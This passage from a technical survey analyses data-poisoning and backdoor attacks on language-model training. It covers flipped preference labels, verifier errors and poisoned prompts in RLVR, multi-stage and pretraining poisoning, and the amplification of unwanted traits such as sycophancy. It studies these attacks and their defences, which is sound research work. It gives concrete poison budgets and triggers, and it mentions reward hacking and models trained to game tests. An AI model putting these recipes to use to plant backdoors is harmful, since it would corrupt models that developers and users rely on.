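where D is the distance between the target and starting weights, n the number of clean comparisons and λ the strength of a penalty on changing the weights. The bound says nothing when it is negative. With 100,000 clean comparisons and λ = 1, D must exceed 167, an enormous distance when every feature vector has a length of at most 1. With λ = 1,000, a distance of about 5 is enough. Nika and colleagues consider the condition mild because attackers usually want behaviour very unlike the original. Whether it holds for a given developer depends heavily on λ, so the theorem doesn't establish that DPO is safer in general.

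### From reward error to lost reward

A developer who cannot list every target needs a bound that covers all of them. Zhou and colleagues derive one by linking errors in the reward weights to the tuned model's behaviour. If the estimated weights are within a distance e of the true ones and every feature vector has a length of at most 1, then the estimated average reward of any chat model is within e of its true average reward. Training picks the model with the highest estimate. At worst, the estimate is e too high for that model and e too low for the best one, so the chosen model's true average reward is at most 2e below the best model's.

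Making e small is the difficult part. If the answers in the dataset never differ in some feature, no number of labels is enough to learn how much raters care about it. Theorists measure this problem with a coverage number, κ. For every direction in feature space, they take the average squared difference between answers from the models of interest and divide it by the average squared difference between the answers that raters compared. κ is the largest of these ratios. The bounds on lost reward grow with √κ, which multiplies both the error from tampering and the sampling error.

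RLHF with worst-case scoring needs coverage only of the model the developer wants to match (relative to a reference model), while standard DPO needs coverage of every model in the class.

Suppose answers vary independently in tone and medical detail. In the raters' comparisons, the average squared difference is 0.25 for tone and 0.0025 for detail. If the desired model differs from the reference model by the same amounts, κ is 1. But the class may also contain an undesired model whose average squared difference in detail is 0.25. For that model κ is 100, which makes the factor √κ in the DPO bound ten times larger.

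This is a weakness of the standard DPO loss, and other methods that tune without a reward model can avoid it. *Square χPO*, by Zhou and colleagues, also tunes the chat model directly but needs coverage of only a single model. The RLHF result does not cover ordinary PPO training, which maximizes one estimated reward with a penalty for straying from the reference model and does not use worst-case scoring.

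### Why averages miss rare backdoors

The loss in these theorems is an average over prompts. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a cue appears in one prompt per million, complete failure on those prompts adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss. A bound of 0.05 would allow complete failure on 5% of prompts. The average also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in training, but an attacker who knows the cue can type it whenever they like.

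Uniform coverage would solve this problem in principle, because a small error in the weights limits the error on every prompt, however rare. The floor is then proportional to α/ξ, where ξ is the smallest average squared difference in any direction. Privacy noise added before the attack raises the floor further. A reward model that can learn a special response to the cue has, in effect, a feature that is zero on all other prompts. If only the attacker's comparisons contain the cue, the average square of that feature is at most α, so ξ is also at most α. The ratio α/ξ is then at least 1, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

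In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, the attacker supplied 0.5% of all labels but every label on prompts with the cue, so no honest labels there could offset the false ones. The theorem also doesn't cover a rater who writes such prompts, because it assumes the attacker can change labels but not prompts. The partition certificates in the previous section apply to each prompt separately, with or without a cue, but they tolerate far fewer false labels.

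### When the platform is dishonest

Entezami and Naseh tested their malicious platform on 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to the platform's classifier. Reversing labels in this subset changed about 6–25% of the whole dataset. A small reward model's overall accuracy fell from 65.7% to 63.7% in the mildest attack and to 59.1% in the most severe. A second reward model's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point when the platform reversed half of the subset. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily mistake such a drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

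The platform then used the corrupted reward models to tune chat models with up to 762 million parameters. Even the mildest attack shifted the scores that a clean reward model gave to the chat models' answers. The shifts did not follow one pattern, and the largest chat model mostly produced poorer text. The models were very small by current standards, and no people judged the answers, so the results show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how strong it would be on a modern system.

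Such a platform can also go further than changing labels. It can train on other data, substitute its own reward model or edit the finished weights. Every bound so far assumes that someone runs the stated algorithm on the stated data, so no value of α describes these actions.

The developer can still test what the platform returns. In RLHF, that includes the reward model, which the developer can check against private comparisons before tuning starts. If the platform reversed every label on one subject, the reward model's accuracy on that subject might fall from 65% to 35%, and 100 private comparisons on it would make the change obvious. This check works only if the platform tunes the chat model with the same reward model it handed over. DPO has no separate reward model, so the first thing the developer can test is the chat model itself. Neither test would find a backdoor unless the test inputs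 happened to include the cue that triggers it.

### Rewards checked by rules

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs tests on the code. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no preference labels that dishonest raters could falsify. Someone still has to supply the prompts, reference answers and tests.

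*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states formally that training maximizes the probability that the checker accepts an answer, which equals the probability of a correct answer only if the checker never accepts a wrong one. Suppose 70% of one model's answers are correct and another 5% are wrong but accepted, while for a second model the figures are 60% and 30%. Training will favour the second model, because the checker accepts 90% of its answers and only 75% of the first model's.

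Some earlier experiments suggested that RLVR could still produce useful learning after 40% of the rewards were randomly flipped. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that real checkers usually follow fixed rules. Random errors favour no particular wrong answer and largely cancel out over many attempts, but a checker with a wrong reference answer rewards the same wrong answer every time.

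The effect of a checker's errors also depends on how they are distributed across prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment with 64 prompts in which the checker accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, while the checker's error rate stayed constant. Training suppressed wrong answers that the checker accepted on few prompts and amplified those it accepted on many.

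This happens because the prompts share one set of model parameters, so training on one prompt affects the model's answers to the others. In the simplest case, training makes a wrong answer more common if the checker accepts it more often than it accepts the model's answers overall. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on all 64 prompts and passes half the time overall. If the checker accepts that answer on eight prompts, its acceptance rate is 12.5% and training discourages it. If the checker accepts it on 48, the rate is 75% and training encourages it. On harder tasks, where the model passes only 10% of the time, eight prompts would be enough for training to encourage the answer. The number of checker errors is therefore a poor measure of the danger. *Wrong the Same Way* recommends that auditors look for accepted wrong answers that the model already tends to give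 on many prompts.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any fault in the checker. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned items to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. They put a cue in the items and designed them so that refusing a harmful request earned no reward. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then gave harmful answers to about 60–76% of prompts with the cue, compared with 11–26% after training on clean data. Without the cue, the models' safety scores changed by less than a point, and they solved ordinary problems about as well as before.

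The usual way of calculating rewards may help explain why so few items were enough. RLVR commonly samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. If the checker accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets a score of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare behaviour as soon as it earns a reward. Guo and colleagues had found that safety-trained models still occasionally produced harmful answers when sampled many times, so training had some harmful answers to reinforce.

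They report that 200 items are enough whatever the size of the dataset, but their largest dataset had only 13,000 items, so the attack may need more in a much larger one. The attacker in their study publishes or contributes training problems. Checks on raters and their labels would not detect this attacker, since the false information is in the prompts. A hash of the poisoned file would not detect the attacker either. The developer would have to inspect the prompts or get them from a trusted source.

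## Bias that enters before anyone labels

Raters can choose only between the answers they are shown. If the better answer in most pairs also has some unwanted trait, honest raters will keep choosing answers that have it, and training can teach the model the trait along with the quality. Every label is correct, so the corrupted fraction α is zero and every guarantee stated in terms of α holds, but the trained model can still be badly biased.

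### A model that skews its own training data

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained a certain common phrase, it gave good answers that kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject, about as often as poor answers that didn't. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. As a check, 20 people picked the best and worst answers to 993 prompts.

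| Which answer mentions "AI" | Ranked by GPT-4.1 | Ranked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the loser | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

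Preference tuning with PPO or DPO raised the share of the model's answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, raised the share from 20% with one answer to 60% with 16. It also amplified nine other traits, including promotion of particular brands, sexism and a concern for the model's own survival. The effect did not depend on the phrase in the prompt. When the researchers linked quality to the word on all prompts, best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 45.4% to 97.2%.

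The link between quality and the word was essential, as two further versions of the model showed:

| Link between quality and the word | Only the winner has it | Only the loser has it | Share of answers with it, best of 1 to best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% to 60% |
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11% to 33% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | No increase |

### Why the guarantees hold and do not help

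When α is zero, the error floor in the bounds of Zhou and colleagues disappears, but the sampling error remains and still depends on the coverage number κ. Among the strongly linked pairs in which only one answer had the word, that answer won 99.7% of the time, compared with about half the time if quality and the word had been independent. For a linear reward with only these two features, the imbalance raises κ to about 170 and makes the bound on sampling error about 13 times larger. More labels would eventually separate the two features, but only because a few pairs break the pattern. If none did, the labels would reveal only the features' combined value.

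These bounds also limit only the loss of reward as raters judge it, so they cannot rule out a trait that raters barely penalize. The tuned models did well by that measure of reward, and GPT-4.1 preferred their answers to the original model's more and more often as the word became more common.

### Why an unbiased reward model is not enough

A developer could use a reward model trained on someone else's data. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models. When two answers had similar content, these chose the one containing the word only 13–30% of the time. Best-of-N sampling with these reward models still made the word more common, because the sampled model's good answers were the ones that contained it.

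Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for a trait to spread. Let g equal 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, with the reward r and the penalty strength β as in the previous section. If training reaches the exact optimum, the share of answers with the trait changes by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. The trait therefore spreads if it is more common among high-reward answers, even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait itself. Suppose 20% of answers have the trait and all of them score higher than the rest by the same amount. If that amount is β, the share rises to 40%, and if it is 5β, the share rises to 97%.

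Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score than answers that corrected the mistake. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

Skewed data can also spread a trait to a model in which the trait had no link to quality. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on their skewed pairs and used them to tune two ordinary models. The share of answers with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. When they mixed skewed pairs into an ordinary preference dataset at 5% of the total, best-of-N sampling amplified the word about as much as it did with the original skewed dataset. In the running example, 5% would be 5,000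 pairs, all with honest labels.

### Mitigations and their cost

Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist misleading patterns. InfoRM is meant to discard information that does not help predict the labels, and RRM adds comparisons with answers to other prompts. Under PPO, at most 59% of answers contained the word with InfoRM and at most 67% with RRM, but the tuned models' answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, respectively. With WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models, the tuned model's answers won more than 90% of the time, but every answer contained the word.

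Another approach was to run five rounds of collecting new pairs from the tuned model and retraining the reward model. By the fifth round, both answers contained the word in 65% of pairs, so the labels on those pairs carried no information about the word. The word then spread much more slowly, but the answers also improved more slowly.

The researchers also built a detector that looks for prompts whose answers fall into two distinct groups with different rewards. It missed 44% of the prompts that contained the phrase, and 56% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms.

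### Whether such links arise by accident

The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and the word, and they made it extreme by teaching the model its poor answers from text that told people to do harmful things. They call it an open question whether the problem emerges in ordinary training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar accident. OpenAI had trained its models to offer a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for that style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in its supervised fine-tuning data, which included earlier models' outputs. The parallel is imperfect because the reward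 may have favoured the words themselves.

Preference datasets also contain accidental patterns, but the measured ones are much weaker. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection. When only one answer was formatted as a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Even in the "weak" version of the "AI" experiment, when only one answer contained the word, that answer won 97% of the time, so the experiment does not show that patterns as weak as those in ordinary data would have a similar effect.

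### Users who rate live answers

A user who rates a chat model's answers can influence both what the model writes and which answers training rewards. Rando and Tramèr's malicious rater had no control over the wording of the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can get some of that control through the prompt. Its simulated attacker, who had only an ordinary user's access, wrote prompts that led the model to produce the desired content in some answers but not others, and approved the answers that contained it. The variation matters because training has little to reinforce if the model gives the same answer every time.

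They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from ratings of single answers. The remaining ratings came from an ordinary dataset.

| Planted content | Attacker's ratings | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
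| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |

Adding 100 malicious ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones was enough to raise the multiple-choice result for false news to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not on their share. This is probably because the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract the malicious ones. The attacker supplied only 1% of all ratings but nearly every rating on the target subject, much as in the concentrated attacks in earlier sections.

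The open-ended results better indicate what other users would see, and they were weak for false facts. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. The reported effects on DPO were 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers, much smaller than those on KTO. Making the model favour insecure code was easier, perhaps because it could already write such code.

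Reading the ratings one at a time might not expose the attack, since each shows a user approving an answer to their own request. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes watching for unusually frequent ratings, sudden shifts from one region and suspiciously regular timing. These signals are better at detecting automated floods of ratings than an attack that needs only a hundred ratings.

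Honest users may skew the data too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they hold the mistaken beliefs in those prompts. If so, having one group write prompts and another judge the answers would reduce sycophancy as well as protect against attackers.

### Answers from independent sources

Hahm and colleagues conclude that prevention probably requires separating quality from the unwanted trait during generation, labelling or optimization. Collecting answers from several unrelated models is one way to do this during generation, because it makes any one model's habits less likely to correlate with quality across the dataset.

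The evidence for this is indirect. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied training in which several participants generate and share answers, and an automatic checker gives each answer a single score. Malicious participants sent correct solutions with unwanted additions. Because the score applied to the whole answer, honest participants' models learned the additions too. When a quarter of the answers were malicious, an irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all the honest models' answers within about 40 rounds.

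When all participants answered the same prompts, the attack failed when the malicious share was very low, because most correct answers lacked the planted content. When one participant supplied every answer to a prompt, the attack still worked at low shares. The two tests planted different content, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Blagoev and colleagues also had another AI model screen the answers. It stopped planted phrases and code but let through correct answers that were needlessly long. It also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions.

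### Matched pairs

A matched pair contains two answers that are as similar as possible except for one trait, so the label shows how much that trait matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that raters had rejected, added an unwanted trait and trained reward models to keep ranking them below the preferred answers. Across five traits, the share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell for vagueness, jargon and length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

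That method works only for traits the developer has thought of. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that matter, such as accuracy, so that no one has to name the unwanted traits. The language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of those qualities. They also pair answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the question. Their approach raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, but that benchmark does not test resistance to a model that skews its own data.

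Matched pairs correct the reward model, but the four public reward models already preferred answers without "AI" in such pairs and still amplified the word. To stop the amplification, a developer could subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer with the trait. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing. If answers that agree with the user all score higher than answers that correct the user by the same amount, the penalty equals that amount. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

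Someone also has to decide which traits to penalize. *BA-DPO* (2026), which deals with raters' biases, notes that preference data determine those biases only up to a common offset. Its method therefore requires the developer to declare which traits count as bias and which as quality.

### Reasons recorded with labels

If raters recorded why they chose an answer, the developer could train separate scores for accuracy, style and other qualities. In the experiment with the word "AI", labels showing that raters chose an answer for its accuracy would make the reward model less likely to favour the word.

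None of the experiments described here tested this with reasons from human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked most of their raters to justify each choice briefly, but measured the reward models only against the choices. The closest evidence comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who had a language model supply the list of qualities. Recording reasons also wouldn't change the answers themselves, so a model whose good answers all mention "AI" would still need other training to produce good answers without it.

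## Tampering at more than one training stage

A developer with separate guarantees for the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference labels does not automatically have a guarantee for the finished model. A bound on preference tuning usually assumes a clean starting model, and poisoned fine-tuning data violates that assumption.

### Poisoned fine-tuning followed by poisoned preferences

Sanderson and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught it to refuse harmful requests. They then applied DPO or PPO, using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference dataset. To poison the fine-tuning data, they added a cue to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. They poisoned the preference data as Rando and Tramèr had, using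 the same cue. Attack success is how often the final model complied with harmful test requests that contained the cue.

The fine-tuning percentages are shares of the refusal examples alone, while the DPO and reward model percentages are shares of all preference pairs. The third column below converts the Qwen3 1.7B results into numbers of records, assuming the same roughly 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr started from.

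| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Records altered (approximate) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and conclude that splitting a budget of 1.5% works better than using it all on DPO. Counting altered records instead strengthens the case for splitting, since the split attack altered about 190 fewer. They describe the last row as a larger total budget (2.5%) that achieved less, but measured in records, that budget is about a third smaller.

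With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect after clean fine-tuning, and poisoned fine-tuning had almost no effect after clean PPO. Together, the two attacks succeeded in the larger models. In Llama, once 5% of the pairs were poisoned, also poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) was enough to make answers to prompts with the cue clearly more harmful. The paper's text describes the smallest model as resistant even at 10%, but one caption reports successful attacks on it, so it is unclear whether resistance depends on size.

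Rando and Tramèr had found that poisoning about 5% of the comparisons was enough by itself under PPO. One possible reason for the difference is that, after training on 4,500 clean refusals, the model produced very few harmful answers for reinforcement learning to reward. Poisoned fine-tuning supplies those answers.

In all these runs, both attacks used the same cue, so they represent one attacker or two who coordinate. Sanderson and colleagues also tested Llama with a different cue for each stage, poisoning 1% of the data at each. After DPO, a clean reward model gave the answers an average score of 1.14 without a cue, 0.44 with the fine-tuning cue and −5.23 with the DPO cue. Using both cues in one prompt gave about the same scores as the DPO cue alone. Two attackers unaware of each other therefore seem to gain little from each other's work.

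### Suppressing a backdoor and removing it

The earlier formula for the optimum of preference tuning, with reward r and penalty strength β, helps explain these results. For a harmful and a safe answer to the same prompt, it means that

log-odds after = log-odds before + (r(harmful) − r(safe))/β,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability divided by the safe answer's. Suppose that on prompts with the cue, the log-odds are −7 after clean fine-tuning (about 0.1% harmful answers) and 2.3 after poisoned fine-tuning (91%). Suppose also that a clean preference stage adds −7 and a poisoned one adds 4.

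| | Clean preference stage | Poisoned preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | −14 (almost 0% harmful) | −3 (5%) |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | −4.7 (0.9%) | 6.3 (99.8%) |

Poisoning only the fine-tuning stage or only the preference stage looks nearly harmless, but poisoning both succeeds almost every time. After poisoned fine-tuning, a clean preference stage cuts harmful answers from 91% to 0.9%, but the model is still 9.3 units closer to harmful behaviour than the clean model. A test that only counts harmful answers would hardly reveal this difference, because 0.9% is so close to 0%.

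Real training stops short of the optimum and can erode a backdoor further. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it, but their two-stage runs can't establish this because they had no clean stage between the two poisoned ones. Their three-stage runs, which test the claim better, put clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with 5% of the pairs poisoned. The backdoor mostly did not return, so against this attack clean DPO worked about as well as removing the backdoor. A backdoor planted in the DPO stage did survive into PPO.

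*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it into different behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes mitigations that stop bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, though some of it still appears in particular contexts. It points to evidence that models represent the general and the conditional behaviour separately, which may be why training can suppress one without suppressing the other.

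A single test right after a clean stage therefore can't show whether the backdoor is gone. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses a more demanding check by fine-tuning the model further, on both harmless data and data chosen to restore the behaviour, to see whether the behaviour returns. The check should include harmless data because earlier researchers built backdoors that stay hidden until a user fine-tunes the model on ordinary data, as *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) recounts.

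### Poison from pretraining

An attacker can also act before any of these stages by publishing text that developers later collect for pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish when its input contained a cue, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

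Souly and colleagues measured the effect right after pretraining and did not determine whether such backdoors survive realistic later training. In separate runs, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, although every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at first.

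In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through the whole pipeline. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a malicious command when a cue appeared. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

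The attack's success rate was low after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. In the largest model, with a cue that could occur naturally in a user's request, the rate was 92.0% after clean supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after clean reinforcement learning. The two smaller models ended at 51.9% and 13.1%. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the attack, which became visible after clean supervised fine-tuning.

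Clean DPO blocked the fine-tuning backdoor in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues but did nothing here, although both groups used Anthropic's harmlessness data. A likely reason is that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which harmlessness data cover. Those data have little to do with which commands an agent runs. A clean stage may protect only against backdoors on the subjects its data cover.

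The attack by Hu and colleagues also needed far more than 250 documents, as its 0.1% share corresponds to roughly 500,000. With 2,500 documents and a rarer cue, success fell to 1.4% in a single run, compared with 20.0% at the full budget. For the naturally occurring cue, switching to another style of document with the same budget reduced success from 92.7% to 3.2%.

### Counting examples instead of percentages

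Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor's success in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the two numbers separately in 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent. No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Chance played a large part near that threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

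More clean data can make a backdoor harder to notice without making it weaker. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of prompts without the cue. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

Given these results, a corrupted fraction can be a misleading measure of an attacker's budget. If an attacker controls a fixed number of records and the developer collects ten times as much clean data, α falls to a tenth. The error floors from earlier sections fall with it, but the backdoor may work as well as before. The theorems still hold, because a rare cue hardly affects the averages they bound. A fraction suits attacks on average opinion, where honest labels counteract false ones. For a backdoor, the number of corrupted records is often a better measure, because no honest record contains the cue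 and so adding honest records does little to counteract it.

Thresholds from a single dataset are therefore hard to apply elsewhere. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,100 comparisons, and we can't tell from their experiments whether an attacker would need 2,100 or 21,000 in a dataset ten times larger. Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning. The required count isn't fixed either, since in the DPO experiments the number of pairs needed for 100% success fell from about 850 to 425 when the attacker had also poisoned about 22 fine-tuning examples.

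Extra clean data does help a developer who uses the partition defence, because that defence tolerates a fixed number of poisoned records. Tolerating 250 poisoned records takes at least 501 models, even when the vote is unanimous. If the developer has 100,000 preference labels, each model would train on about 200. Ten million labels would raise that to about 20,000, which could make each model much more accurate.

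### Clean data that strengthens the poison

An attack can depend on clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts containing a certain name. The 5,000 resulting examples contained numbers and no German. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on these examples, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had produced from prompts without the name and without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name and never otherwise.

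Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned examples, with no clean ones, produced at most 4.0%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a linear model that has one weight for the task and one for the cue. In the poisoned examples, the task and the cue always appear together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with the trait. A penalty on large weights favours the task, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the explanation. The predicted share of the trait that appears when the cue is present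 is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match, and a and c set how strongly the penalty resists crediting the task and the cue. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 matching clean ones. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%. With only 250 poisoned examples it can never exceed 14%, so a minimum count remains.

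The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 970 examples, some or all of which showed an assistant following an instruction to game the test for a task. When all the examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned. When only 20% were of this kind and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the figure was 15.7%. It was 6.0% when the clean data were mathematics problems instead.

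A developer who tests each vendor's data by training a separate model on it could therefore approve data that becomes harmful when the sources are combined. The cue might be a formatting habit unique to one vendor. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardizing such features before combining sources, but have not tested this. The developer can still keep raters' pseudonyms for the batch checks, in a separate column that is never given to the model. The experiments used small models and supervised fine-tuning, with clean and poisoned examples in one dataset, so it is unknown whether a clean later stage can strengthen earlier poison in the same way.

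### What a guarantee for the whole pipeline would need

For two stages, a combined guarantee requires three bounds:

1. However the attacker uses the fine-tuning budget, the fine-tuned model stays within a distance e₁ of the model that clean data would have produced.
2. From every starting model within that distance, corrupted preference data shift the final model by at most e₂ compared with clean preference data.
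3. Clean preference tuning multiplies the distance between two starting models by at most K.

The final model is then within Ke₁ + e₂ of the model an entirely clean pipeline would produce. If e₁ is 0.1 and e₂ is 0.2, this bound is 0.25 when K is 0.5 and 0.6 when K is 4. A third stage would multiply the bound by its own K and add its own shift.

Bounds for preference tuning usually give the second item for one clean starting model, but not the third. K would be zero for a stage that always reaches the same optimum, such as fitting a linear reward model with a suitable penalty on large weights. RLHF and DPO both keep the model close to its starting point, so the starting point normally still has some effect.

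In the log-odds example, K is exactly 1. Poisoned fine-tuning shifts the log-odds by 9.3 and poisoned preferences shift them by 11, for a total of 20.3. Without an attack the log-odds are −14, so the model can withstand a shift of 14 before harmful answers become more likely than safe ones. Either attack alone stays within that margin, but the two together exceed it. A developer who compares each stage's bound with the whole margin can therefore miss the combined danger, even if the bounds add up correctly.

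Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, compute bounds on a model's parameters that could carry over from one training stage to the next. Their method tracks a region containing every set of parameters that training could reach under any permitted change to the data. Each training step starts from the whole region left by the previous step and allows for corrupted data in the current batch. The standard version assumes a single known starting point, but the method can also start from a region, which takes more computation and gives looser bounds. A developer could then use the final region from fine-tuning as the starting region for DPO.

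This is difficult because the region can grow quickly. Suppose each batch has 100 labels and the attacker can flip five. A flip changes a label's pull on a score gap by 1, so the average pull changes by up to 0.05. With a step size of 0.1, the gap can move by 0.005 per step, and by 5 over 1,000 steps if the calculation ignores how honest labels pull it back. Sosnin and colleagues can compute tighter regions, but this takes much more computation, and they work mainly with simple feed-forward networks. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also call their certificates composable, but these cover combinations of different kinds of tampering, such as altered inputs and flipped labels, rather than tampering at successive stages.

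Partitioning is a simpler way to cover both stages. Ghitu and Wicker limit their certificate for preference tuning to changes in the preference data, but the same counting argument would cover fine-tuning too if the developer also split the fine-tuning data and ran a complete pipeline on each part. Each poisoned record, at either stage, would then affect only one of the final models, so records from both stages would count toward a single total. The 80-to-20 vote in the earlier example would still withstand any 29 added records, whether they were fine-tuning examples, preference pairs or a mixture.

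That is still a small number of altered records. The split attack on Qwen3 1.7B altered about 450. To withstand that many, a defender would need more than 900 models, each fine-tuned on about 27 examples, even with a unanimous vote. A backdoor from pretraining would still be in every model.
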